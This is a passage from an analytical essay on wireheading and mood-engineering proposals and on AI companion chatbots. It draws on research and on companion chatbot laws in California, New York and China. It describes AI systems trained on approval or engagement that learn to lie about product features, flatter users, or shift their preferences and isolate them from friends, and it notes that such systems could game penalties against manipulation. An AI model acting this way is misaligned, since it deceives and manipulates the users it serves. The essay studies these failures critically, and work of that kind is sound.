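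His *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* describes the extreme alternative, utilitronium, which is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and nothing else. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of pleasure over pain, seems committed to converting everything within reach into it, including people. The "shockwave" is a wave of self-copying probes that would spread utilitronium through nearby galaxies at close to the speed of light.

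Pearce explains why almost nobody finds this attractive. People feel that a being in undifferentiated bliss wouldn't be them, whereas someone with a raised hedonic set-point would keep most of their memories and values. He also thinks constant, uniform stimulation of the reward system is incompatible with critical thought, because intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad stimuli. He expects evolution to select against creatures whose bliss isn't about anything, because such bliss doesn't guide what they do.

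These reasons suggest that uniform bliss wouldn't suit a thinking creature that has to survive, but they don't show that it would be bad for something that machines looked after. Pearce accepts this in his 2026 posts. He says people could have unvarying bliss if they handed the signalling role of mood over to AI, though he calls this more radical than what he proposes. He has also suggested a compromise in which utilitronium fills the rest of the universe and leaves an island of thinking beings alone. He doesn't feel obliged to build any utilitronium. As a self-described negative utilitarian, he gives ending suffering priority over adding pleasure, and he says this view creates no duty to destroy a happy civilisation to create more bliss.

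### What the 2026 revision changes

A new version of the essay, *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (2026), names Pearce as its author. But his site, HedWeb, hosts both the new version and a transcript in which Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, writes it in response to a one-sentence request, so its wording isn't good evidence of what Pearce thinks. It also gives no references for its many claims about neuroscience.

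The 1999 essay mentions the distinction between wanting and liking as a complication, but it also claims that pleasure itself shows no tolerance and that stimulating the brain's pleasure centres never becomes boring. The most important change in the revision is that wanting now drives the rat, which isn't blissful at all. If that is right, the rat's steady lever pressing is no evidence for the old claim. But the revision goes further than Berridge did when it calls the rat "urgently miserable".

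The revision therefore aims to increase liking, but it warns of a danger the original didn't discuss: a creature with more liking but no wanting might lie contentedly and do nothing. To avoid this, it proposes raising the minimum level of mood while leaving the wanting system intact. As evidence that this is possible, it describes patients with severe depression who regained interest in work and other people after deep brain stimulation, without any compulsion to press a button. This supports treating depression, but it doesn't show that people whose mood was already normal would keep their drive if their mood rose much higher.

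The revision also answers critics who compare genetic happiness to an AI that hacks its reward. According to the revision, nobody designed human beings with a goal for which pleasure is a proxy, so there is no gap between proxy and goal to exploit. This reply is weak, because a signal can be wrong even if nobody designed it. An amputee, for example, may feel pain in a foot that is no longer there to be injured. The revision itself warns that our evaluations must keep tracking what we care about, which concedes that they can fail to do so.

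### Are genes the only way?

Pearce argued in 1999 that social reform and psychotherapy can't make people durably happy, because mood returns to a set-point that genes largely determine. *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project*, a critique the blogger reductholism wrote with Claude's help, argues that Pearce combines two separate theories. Brickman and Campbell introduced the treadmill in 1971 and made no claim about genes. Lykken and Tellegen added the genetic set-point in 1996, based on twin studies in which genetic differences accounted for 44–52% of the variation in well-being.

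Later research suggests the set-point is less rigid. According to reductholism, Cummins found that each person's well-being stays within a band about 18–20 points wide on a 100-point scale, and that severe difficulties can push people out of it. Headey used a long-running German survey to argue that life goals, religion and choice of activities can change well-being in the long term. Most researchers still accept that people adapt and that genes matter, but they disagree about how much.

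Even a high genetic share wouldn't show that only genetic changes can help. It describes why people in one population differ, not how much a new intervention could change all of them. Differences in height are largely genetic, but better food has made whole populations taller. The revision compares a low set-point to PKU, an inherited disease that can cause severe brain damage. But doctors prevent that damage with a special diet, so a genetic problem can have a non-genetic remedy.

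reductholism sees a further tension, in that the set-point has to resist ordinary efforts to change it but yield to gene editing. This isn't a contradiction. A thermostat brings a room back to 18 degrees however often somebody opens the window, and one turn of the dial still changes the temperature. The difficulty is that nobody has found a dial for mood. The revision reports that large genetic studies have linked hundreds of variants to well-being, with small effects. Pearce's own 2026 list of about a dozen promising genes comes with the warning that many genes affect each trait, and that each gene can affect several traits.

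### Would a happier mind still notice bad news?

Under the simple rule, raising the set-point preserves every difference in how news affects mood. Good news still adds 10 points and bad news still subtracts 10. But if mood can't exceed 100 and the set-point is 95, news worth 10 points and news worth 40 both raise mood to 100 and feel the same. Engineers would have to raise the ceiling too, or compress the differences into a smaller range, where they would be easier to miss. Pearce wants to raise the ceiling, but no experiment has shown how to do so permanently.

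Some decisions also depend on the level of a person's mood. Someone with a set-point of 80 can still tell which of two jobs feels better. But if they would leave a bad job only once their mood stayed below 45, they will never leave it unless that threshold rises too. A dip to 70 has to feel like a reason to change something while still feeling pleasant. Lovemaking suggests that pleasant dips can guide people from moment to moment, but it doesn't show that they could lead someone to leave a bad marriage.

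The best evidence that cheerfulness and good judgement can go together comes from hyperthymic people, who are naturally optimistic and enjoy life most of the time. *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (Qualia Computing, 2016) excerpts Pearce, who notes that ordinary people think hyperthymics see the world through rose-tinted spectacles, while hyperthymics think everyone else is too gloomy. Nobody has a neutral mood from which to judge who is right. Happy people who function well show that a moderately higher mood set-point is possible, but they are still within the normal human range, so they aren't evidence about moods far above it.

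People who feel almost no pain can injure themselves without noticing. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes a case report about a patient who never needed painkillers for her dental and vein operations. She had burned and cut herself many times without pain, and often smelled her burning flesh before she noticed the injury. Pearce can reply that he wants to replace pain's warning signal rather than delete it. In that case, finding genes that remove pain is not enough, because something else has to warn people about dangers such as a hot stove.

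A mood can also convey the right information and still seem wrong. BLTC Research's *Superhappiness*, another of Pearce's texts, lists "inappropriate responses" among ten objections to radical mood enrichment. If Martin had had a very high set-point, his mood on the day his wife died might have dipped to a level that most people would now call happy. The dip would register that something terrible had happened. But if happiness should be a fitting response to a person's life, as Nozick thought, pleasant grief would be the wrong response to her death.

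### Three kinds of euphoria

Gómez-Emilsson worries more about getting stuck in one kind of happiness. He distinguishes three:

- Fast euphoria is energetic, like the effect of stimulants, exercise or looking forward to something great.
- Slow euphoria is calm, like the effect of opioids or a hug from someone you love.
- Spiritual euphoria comes from how a person sees the big picture, and people seek it through philosophy, meditation, prayer or psychedelic drugs.

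Fast and slow euphoria restate a standard way of classifying emotions by how pleasant and how energetic they are. Rotating those two axes by 45 degrees gives

fast = (pleasantness + energy) / √2

slow = (pleasantness − energy) / √2.

A very pleasant, very energetic mood therefore scores high on fast euphoria and near zero on slow euphoria. Spiritual euphoria has less support because the evidence for it comes from Gómez-Emilsson's own study of drug effects.

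He did look for traces of it in a larger dataset. Hundreds of thousands of social network users had recorded their moods by choosing from 176 words, and he calculated how likely each emotion was to follow each other emotion. "Blessed", "blissful" and "loved" predicted unusually long periods of positive emotion, and users who gave religious or spiritual reasons for their mood tended to stay positive for longer. He suggests that spiritual euphoria may partly escape the treadmill in a few lucky people. But people who stay happy for other reasons may also be more inclined to call themselves blessed. He doesn't expect meditation or prayer to work for everyone.

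### How wireheading goes wrong

According to Gómez-Emilsson, drugs fail because they trigger two kinds of negative feedback. Each dose works less well than the last, and stopping produces the opposite of the mood the person wanted, so stimulants leave people mildly depressed and calming drugs leave them anxious. This is ordinary pharmacology, but his claim that electrodes avoid both problems and produce bliss that doesn't fade is weaker, because it again treats how much a subject presses for stimulation as a measure of pleasure.

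Even if people could enjoy fast euphoria for as long as they liked, without tolerance or withdrawal, Gómez-Emilsson thinks it would take over their lives, because it reinforces whatever they happen to be doing when they feel it. He points to people on methamphetamine who repeat one pleasant task, such as a game, for tens of hours. Fast euphoria also narrows people's sense of who they are to the present moment, and someone who doesn't identify with their future self doesn't save for retirement.

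He considers slow euphoria safer and thinks it might even help people take a longer view, but too much of it makes them unproductive. Intense spiritual states can change what people believe about the world. He predicts that a whole generation will probably be "lost" to wireheading with a single kind of euphoria. He offers no estimate or data for this, but the risk he describes is familiar from addiction.

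### Taking turns

His solution is to keep some negative feedback and redirect it. Each kind of euphoria would temporarily weaken itself and make the next kind easier to reach. Fast euphoria would lead to spiritual euphoria, spiritual to slow, and slow back to fast. His example is Leona and Link, a genetically engineered pair who work with great energy in the morning, become creative and mystical in the afternoon, and relax deeply at night. They feel good all day but never feel compelled to stay in one state.

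Some invented numbers show why this might work. If someone enjoying a state has a 90% chance of staying in it each hour, they remain there for an average of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 hours. If their chance of staying falls from 90% to 60%, then 30%, then zero, the average is

1 + 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 2.6 hours.

In effect, Gómez-Emilsson wants satiation without tolerance or withdrawal. Appetite already works somewhat like this, since a good meal makes eating less appealing and resting more appealing. But nobody has built such a cycle for euphoria. He expects the research to cost billions of dollars, and the brain mechanism that would link one euphoria to the next is his own conjecture.

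Unlike Pearce's proposal, the cycle also doesn't respond to events. Leona's mood depends on the time of day and her previous mood, so if her company collapsed at nine in the morning, the cycle alone would still make her enthusiastic. Pearce's gradients would register the collapse, but they wouldn't stop someone from spending forty years in a single pleasant mood, as the cycle would.

Gómez-Emilsson lists seven traits that such people should have, and they cover more than the cycle provides:

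1. They always feel at least somewhat good.
2. They have an accurate picture of their physical and social surroundings.
3. They are free to explore every known state of consciousness.
4. They can produce information that is useful to others.
5. They have protection against mind control and unconscious bonds.
6. They can get out of emotional, mental and social loops.
7. They can make others happier in ways those others didn't know were possible.

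The cycle might provide the first and sixth. He would have to engineer the others separately, and some may conflict. A person who can enter any state at will might choose one that distorts their picture of the world.

### Competing with minds that don't care how they feel

The requirement to be useful comes from an argument about competition. Gómez-Emilsson defines a "pure replicator" as an intelligence that doesn't care whether its own conscious states, or anyone else's, feel good or bad, and that puts everything into surviving and reproducing. He has in mind both future digital workers who spend almost every moment on boring tasks and people who take drugs such as modafinil to stay alert and earn more. Such minds put no effort into enjoying life, so he fears they will gradually crowd out those that do.

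A small difference in growth rates, if it lasts, is enough for one group to take over. Suppose two competing groups start equally rich, and the replicators' wealth grows by 5% a year while the happy group's grows by 4%. After a century, the replicators have (1.05 / 1.04)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as much wealth, and after a thousand years about 14,000 times as much. But this result depends entirely on the assumption that feeling good slows growth on balance. If contented minds work better and grow faster by the same margin, they take over instead. Gómez-Emilsson describes Link and Leona as working at full capacity, so his example leaves open which assumption is right.

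He proposes that wireheads earn their living by exploring consciousness. They would join research collectives, discover new kinds of happiness, and sell instructions for producing them. He judges this plan by a standard from evolutionary game theory, which says that a lasting strategy must do well against strong rivals, do well among its own kind, and resist rivals designed to exploit it. For instance, players who always cooperate do well together, but a player who always cheats can exploit them. He thinks the collectives would help each other and could defend themselves, partly by admitting only benevolent people.

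Whether the collectives could compete with strong rivals depends on their customers. Pure replicators don't care how they feel, so they have no reason to buy happiness, and Gómez-Emilsson admits that a society of them would have no use for the collectives. His plan can therefore work only while many people still care about feeling good, so he wants to act early, while people still spend a lot on films, music and other pleasures. This shows at most that happy minds could support themselves financially in a world like ours, not that they would win in the future he fears.

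### Who sets the level, and can they undo it?

In 1999 Pearce asked who would make the decisions, and left the question open. He suggested that if people stopped ageing, society would have to regulate births, and he hoped it would favour genes for kindness. Whoever granted permission to have children would then have enormous power. He also expects parents to choose their children's temperament. The child can't consent, although the revision points out that nobody chooses their natural set-point either. This weakens the idea that leaving genes alone respects a child's choice, but it doesn't guarantee that parents or governments would choose well. A government that controlled people's moods could also make them more willing to accept its rule.

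A commenter on Qualia Computing objected that powerful people would get the technology first and might use it to dominate others. Gómez-Emilsson agreed that bliss doesn't make people care about anyone else. The drug MDMA tends to make people feel warm towards others, and he hopes that safe, lasting states like the one it produces would make powerful people kinder, but he adds "who knows".

Some changes are much easier to reverse than others. People can usually stop taking a drug, and a surgeon can switch off an electrode. A change to an embryo's genes stays with the person for life and can pass to their descendants. Pearce's posts link to a *Nature* news report from June 2026 on the first precise genome editing of human embryos. The technique is still far from ready for clinical use.

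It would also be hard to know whether to reverse a change. Someone whose mood is always high will probably say they are glad of the change, but they might say that even if it was a bad one. Their earlier wishes aren't a reliable standard either, as with Martin's changed desires.

Pearce calls something similar a "bootstrap" problem. Replying on HedWeb to people who want to wait until we are wiser, he suggests that we may understand the consequences of enhancing ourselves only after we have done it. He takes this as a reason not to wait, but it is at least as good a reason to take small, reversible steps, starting with adults who have severe depression and can compare their lives before and after. Pearce (2009) admits that he glossed over many pitfalls, which he thinks are worth risking for a world without cruelty.

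### Is a raised set-point still wireheading?

Pearce's proposal has the first two elements of wireheading, because mood normally tracks how a person's life is going and a genetic change would raise it directly. Whether it has the third, that the good does not follow, depends on the case. For a hedonist, the extra pleasure is itself the good. For someone with depression, whose mood is far lower than their life warrants, raising it is medicine because it corrects a faulty signal. For someone whose mood was already about right, the extra 30 points correspond to nothing in their life, though changes in their mood still track changes in how their life is going.

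The fourth element, reinforcement, is missing, because a person whose parents edited their genes took no action that the person could repeat. So Pearce is right that his proposal isn't wireheading, at least when parents make the change once, before birth. An adult who could keep turning up their own set-point, and enjoyed each increase, would be much closer to wireheading.

Gómez-Emilsson's cycle fits the definition better, because he wants the movement from one euphoria to the next to be reinforcing. Whether it counts as wireheading depends on the definition's third element. If Leona's enthusiasm leads to good work and her calm to real rest, the good does follow, and little about her life is hollow. But if the cycle runs equally well while she achieves nothing, she is still wireheading, even though her euphoria varies.

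### Holding a companion to the same conditions

Both authors want happiness that lasts, responds to events, leaves people free to move on, and doesn't put somebody else in charge, though neither sets out these conditions for chatbots. The table applies them to an AI companion.

| Condition | Could a better companion meet it? |
|---|---|
| Feelings still vary with how things are going | Yes, if its approval varies too |
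| The user can move on to other states and activities | Partly |
| The user controls the settings and can undo them | Yes, if the company allows it |
| The user remains useful and kind to others | Partly, by encouraging it |
| The usual level of mood rises and stays up | Not by conversation alone |

A companion that praises every poem equally is uniformly rewarding, which is the fault Pearce finds in electrodes. If a good poem and a bad one both earn 9 out of 10, the user learns nothing from the score. A companion with gradients of praise might give them 9 and 7. Both replies would be kind, and the user could still tell which poem was better. A chatbot could do this, but training on approval may raise the 7 to a 9.

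A companion that only soothes keeps its user in slow euphoria. A better one could be lively in the morning, calmer at night, and willing to end the conversation. However, Gómez-Emilsson wants the person to become satiated, and a companion can change only its own behaviour, so a user who still wants soothing can open another app. The same limit applies to kindness. A companion can suggest that the user call their sister, but it can't make the user care about her.

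Control depends mostly on who can change the settings. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a single number set the chatbot's warmth, and a company could let users choose that number. A companion is also far easier to give up than an edited gene, although the grief after Replika's update shows that giving one up can still hurt.

A companion supplies a stimulus but doesn't change the set-point. Under the simple rule, a conversation that added 10 points every day would hold mood 20 points above the set-point, since each boost adds to what remains of earlier ones. If the user got used to the companion and the boost shrank to 3 points, mood would settle only 6 points above it. If the conversations stopped, mood would drift back to the set-point. Users' enjoyment of warm chatbots fell over a month, which suggests that the boost does shrink. Research by Sheldon, Boehm and Lyubomirsky, which reductholism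 describes, suggests that variety and continued appreciation slow adaptation, so a companion could stay enjoyable for longer by changing what it offers. A company trying to increase engagement would do the same, and the user's mood would still depend on returning to the companion.

A companion might raise someone's usual mood indirectly. If Headey is right that goals and activities can shift well-being for years, a chatbot that persuaded Martin to join a choir could make a lasting difference. But the benefit would come from the choir, and Martin would keep it even if he deleted the app.

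## What would make a companion serve its user's good?

A companion could change what Martin wants from his evenings by talking him into joining a choir or by talking him out of seeing his friends. Designers who want the first outcome and not the second have to decide whether the companion should serve the wants he had when he installed the app, the wants he has now, or the wants he would have had without it.

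### Which Martin should judge?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this question mathematically. Standard reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on the user's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state. The same person can therefore score the same evening differently in different cognitive states, and the designers have to choose which state's scores to add up.

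In one of their examples, a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist who is glad of the change. In a similar invented case, a man named Martin has a companion that each week either belittles his friends or leaves his friendships alone. If it belittles them, he wants only the companion the following week. Otherwise, he goes back to his old self. The old Martin gives a week of belittling −10 points, and the changed Martin gives it +10. Both give 0 to a week when the companion leaves his friendships alone.

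Suppose the companion disparages Martin's friends for four weeks. If Martin scores each week by his view at the time, the total is −10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 20, which is more than the 0 for leaving them alone. If he scores all four weeks by his final view, the total is 40. If he scores them by his original view, it is −40. The table applies the eight criteria that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Criterion | Whose wants count | Does it run down his friends? | Main weakness |
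|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Martin's in each week | Yes | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final | Martin's at the end | Yes | Ignores what he wanted earlier |
| Initial | Martin's at the start | No | Can lock in his starting wants |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the companion | No | Gives up on improving on them |
| Constrained real-time | Martin's in each week, but the companion may not alter how they develop | No | May leave it little to do |
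| Myopic | Martin's now, ignoring the future | No | Allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged | Those of a version someone has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Someone has to pick |
| Unambiguous | Those of every version, none of which may do worse than without the companion | No | Often allows only doing nothing |

Five of the criteria protect Martin's friendships, but they also block good influence when the ratings are the same. Suppose Martin is shy and the companion pushes him to go to choir practice. The old Martin rates each week of this −10, and the Martin who has come to love singing rates it +10. The five criteria would rule out the choir too. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence in their own example can also seem welcome if the story is changed and the mathematics kept the same. They conclude that each of the eight criteria either risks unwanted influence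 or is too cautious to be practical.

An AI that serves a person's original wants can still change those wants. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. An assistant that helped him achieve his ambition would change what he wants, and he would then wish it hadn't helped.

The model assumes that designers know what people want and how those wants change. In practice designers would have to estimate both, but even with perfect knowledge they would still have to decide which self to serve. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory for making that choice.

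### Asking for the rating later

People usually rate a chatbot's advice before they know how it will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens if raters see the outcome first. In the main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who can learn about three products only by asking it. During training, a language model played the shopper, chose a product and rated the chatbot. It gave the rating either immediately or after seeing a simulated outcome, such as the chosen television lacking the 8K screen the shopper needed.

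Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but reduced the benefit to the shopper, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Two hundred people then shopped with chatbots trained in the two ways. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements, and buyers could then return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
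|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would see no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The method can work even if the simulated outcomes aren't perfectly accurate. The simulator predicts what a product will be like without relying on the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

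This is good evidence about shopping, where the customer wants an 8K screen both before and after the conversation. Hindsight can correct a false belief about the product, but not a change in what the person wants, because the companion has changed the person who gives the later rating. If the companion has made Martin lose interest in other people, he may rate it highly five years later, as under the final criterion in the table. His next five years would also be much harder to simulate than a television delivery, and Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events will need more adaptive simulations.

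### Measuring outcomes over months

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that developers should train for people's well-being over months and years. The paper is a position piece by Google researchers and reports no new experiment. It warns that recommender platforms tried something similar when they moved from counting clicks to optimising "long-term value", but mostly measured that value by whether users stayed. That measure can leave problems such as addiction untouched or make them worse.

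Carroll and colleagues explain why planning further ahead can either help or harm. Clickbait gets clicks today but makes people trust the feed less, so a system that plans for the long term learns to avoid it. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to change people and benefit from the change. If each week is scored by Martin as he is that week, disparaging his friends loses 10 points over one week, breaks even over two and gains points over three or more. They also prove a general result for a simplified case in which the change is permanent. A system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could.

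The safety of looking further ahead therefore depends on the outcome the companion is trained to aim for. Questionnaires about well-being would be a better target than return visits, but they are hard to train on. If Martin's companion writes 50 replies an evening, it writes about 9,000 in six months, and nobody can tell from one score at the end which of them helped. His score also depends on his health, his family and everything else in his life. Denton and colleagues add that diary studies and repeated surveys are hard to run at scale, and that their results usually arrive after developers have finished the model.

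A company could also improve such a score without helping anyone. Suppose 80 users rate their lives at 7 out of 10 and 20 rate them at 3, for an average of 6.2. If the 20 unhappy users delete the app and the company surveys only its remaining users, the average rises to 7. A companion trained on the answers might learn to make people report that they are doing well even when they aren't.

Long-term outcomes may be more useful for deciding which version to release than for training individual replies. A company could give a random half of its users the new version and survey both halves six months later, including the people who had quit. Rivals could release several versions in the meantime, but the company would learn about long-term effects that a week of usage data can't show.

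### Penalising changes in what people want

Designers could also penalise a system for changing its users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users of a recommender. They first trained a model on past choices to predict how people's preferences would move under a new recommender. Then they trained the recommender on the sum of three scores:

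engagement judged by current preferences + engagement judged by initial preferences + engagement judged by "natural" preferences

"Natural" preferences are those the user would have developed with a feed of random items, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. A recommender that pulls people far from both their initial and their natural preferences does poorly on the second and third scores, even if they click a lot.

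In the simulation, a far-sighted recommender without the penalty scored 7.5 on current preferences and about −0.1 on initial ones. With the penalty, it scored 5.3 and 6.2. The paper calls the drop in engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender, and they don't claim that it always does in real feeds.

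A system could game the penalty, because designers can't observe preferences and have to estimate them. A recommender trained without the penalty on the researchers' learned model of users had an estimated total score of 7.2, but its true score was 3.4. The estimates still ranked the penalised recommender well above this one. But a system trained hard against such a penalty would be rewarded for any influence the estimates missed.

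The natural baseline for a companion is also unclear. A companion that sent random replies would be useless, so the closest equivalent is probably a similar person without a companion. If that person would have grown more withdrawn, the penalty would count against a companion that prevented this, and it would also discourage the choir.

### Cooler companions and happier endings

A simpler change is to make companions less relationship-seeking by default. The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots suggests that the average user would probably lose little and see little change in their health, so the case for this change depends mostly on whether it would help the minority who might become heavily attached.

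A default is also easy to undo. Users can choose a warmer setting or another app, and a company that tests its defaults by user ratings would probably make them warmer again. Regulators could check the initial setting fairly easily, but a company could comply with a reserved opening message and then let the companion become warmer over the following weeks.

Knox and colleagues suggest giving the relationship an ending. Human relationships end or fade for many ordinary reasons, but a companion can continue indefinitely, and some Replika users report guilt about "abandoning" theirs. They compare this with Tamagotchis, the electronic pets of the 1990s, which died if neglected and upset many children. But some Tamagotchis could grow up, find a partner and leave home, which gave the child a happy way to stop playing. Knox and colleagues offer this as one possible tactic and haven't tested it with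 companions. An app could easily abuse it by staging a touching farewell and then immediately introducing a new companion.

### Friction and prompts towards other people

Kirk and colleagues discuss "friction by design", which means deliberately making an AI slightly harder to use when relying on it might weaken a person's own abilities. A companion might end a conversation after an hour, wait before answering late at night, or suggest that Martin take a problem to his sister. They also think a companion could use sound arguments to help a user change their behaviour, if the user wants this.

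That condition doesn't settle what to do when the user changes their mind. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but agreeing would make her earlier instruction pointless.

One compromise would be to let users set their own limits on a settings page that the companion can't see or discuss, with changes taking effect after a delay of, say, a week. Martin could still turn off his reminders to see his friends. But the companion couldn't gain an extra hour with him tonight by persuading him to do so, so it would have less incentive to learn to persuade him.

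Friction can also fail in small ways. If developers reward a companion for suggesting human contact, it will make suggestions whether or not anyone follows them. If they reward it when users say they called a friend, it may learn to coax users into saying so, whether or not they did. And a companion that delivers its own break reminder can turn it into a guilt trip, like those some apps already produce when users say goodbye. It would be safer for the app to show the reminder outside the conversation, in words the companion didn't write.

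### How far the law reaches

These measures may all reduce engagement, so a company has little commercial reason to adopt them on its own. Charging a flat subscription helps a little, because extra hours of conversation then add costs but no revenue. But the company still benefits from users who can't bear to lose their companion, because they will renew.

The California Legislature has tried to change this with SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October. The law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so a general-purpose chatbot can count. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users in crisis to help. From July 2027, they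 must report each year how many such referrals they made. The law lets anyone injured by a violation sue, but it does not restrict what a companion is trained to maximise.

An earlier draft came closer by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The same clause covered rewards given at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines use to hold people's attention. Companies could still have chosen between versions of a companion by engagement, but the clause would have restricted how companions behave and given regulators a behaviour to test for. The enacted law omits both this clause and the draft's requirement for regular outside audits.

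In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and whose parents have sued OpenAI. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Operators must establish their users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child's companion can't send push notifications or remember earlier conversations, though there are some exceptions to the memory rule from age 16. Use is limited to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings.

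The limits don't change the training objective directly, but they reduce what a company can gain from it. If a child can't use the companion for a third hour, the company earns nothing by training it to keep them that long. The limits don't protect adults unless the operator chooses to treat everyone as a child.

The law may affect training more directly through the inspections it requires. Operators must assess the risks of each new or substantially modified companion before release, and Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* reports that they must also commission independent child safety audits. Auditors could learn what the company optimises by asking which scores the developers trained on and used to choose between versions. They would probably miss this if they only read sample conversations.

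Another law Newsom signed the same day bars certain platforms from offering under-16s addictive features such as autoplay and feeds of recommended posts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Legislators can name autoplay and a company can switch it off, but a companion holds its user largely through the conversation itself, which is much harder to describe in a statute.

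New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and covers adults as well as children. It requires a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. At the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, the companion must also remind the user that it isn't human. As enacted, the law doesn't regulate the companion's training objective.

China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than the American laws by barring providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction. This ban comes close to regulating the training objective, but a company can truthfully deny having any of these goals if it rewarded its model only for return visits and never intended the dependence that followed.

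In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their companions for harm. Because the companies are legally obliged to answer, such an inquiry can reveal what they train their models to optimize. But the orders didn't require any company to change how it trained its models.

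### What companies say and what outsiders can check

Companies describe their aims differently. Meta's researchers wrote that they optimised their AI characters for engagement. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cares more about whether people get done what they came to ChatGPT to do than about how long they spend there. It also tracks whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. That may well be true for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but someone who comes for comfort might return often whether the companion helps them or only soothes them.

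The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI also publicly supported Adam's Law. This support is some evidence that the company accepts limits on how children use its products, but it doesn't show what the company rewards in training.

To check a company's claim that it puts users' well-being first, outsiders would need to see how it labelled its training data, which measurements it used to choose between versions, and what it found when it tested those versions on users. They would learn most from cases in which the measurements conflicted. The company should be able to name a version that people used more, or rated more highly, but that it rejected because it was bad for them. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is a partial example, since the company had already released it.
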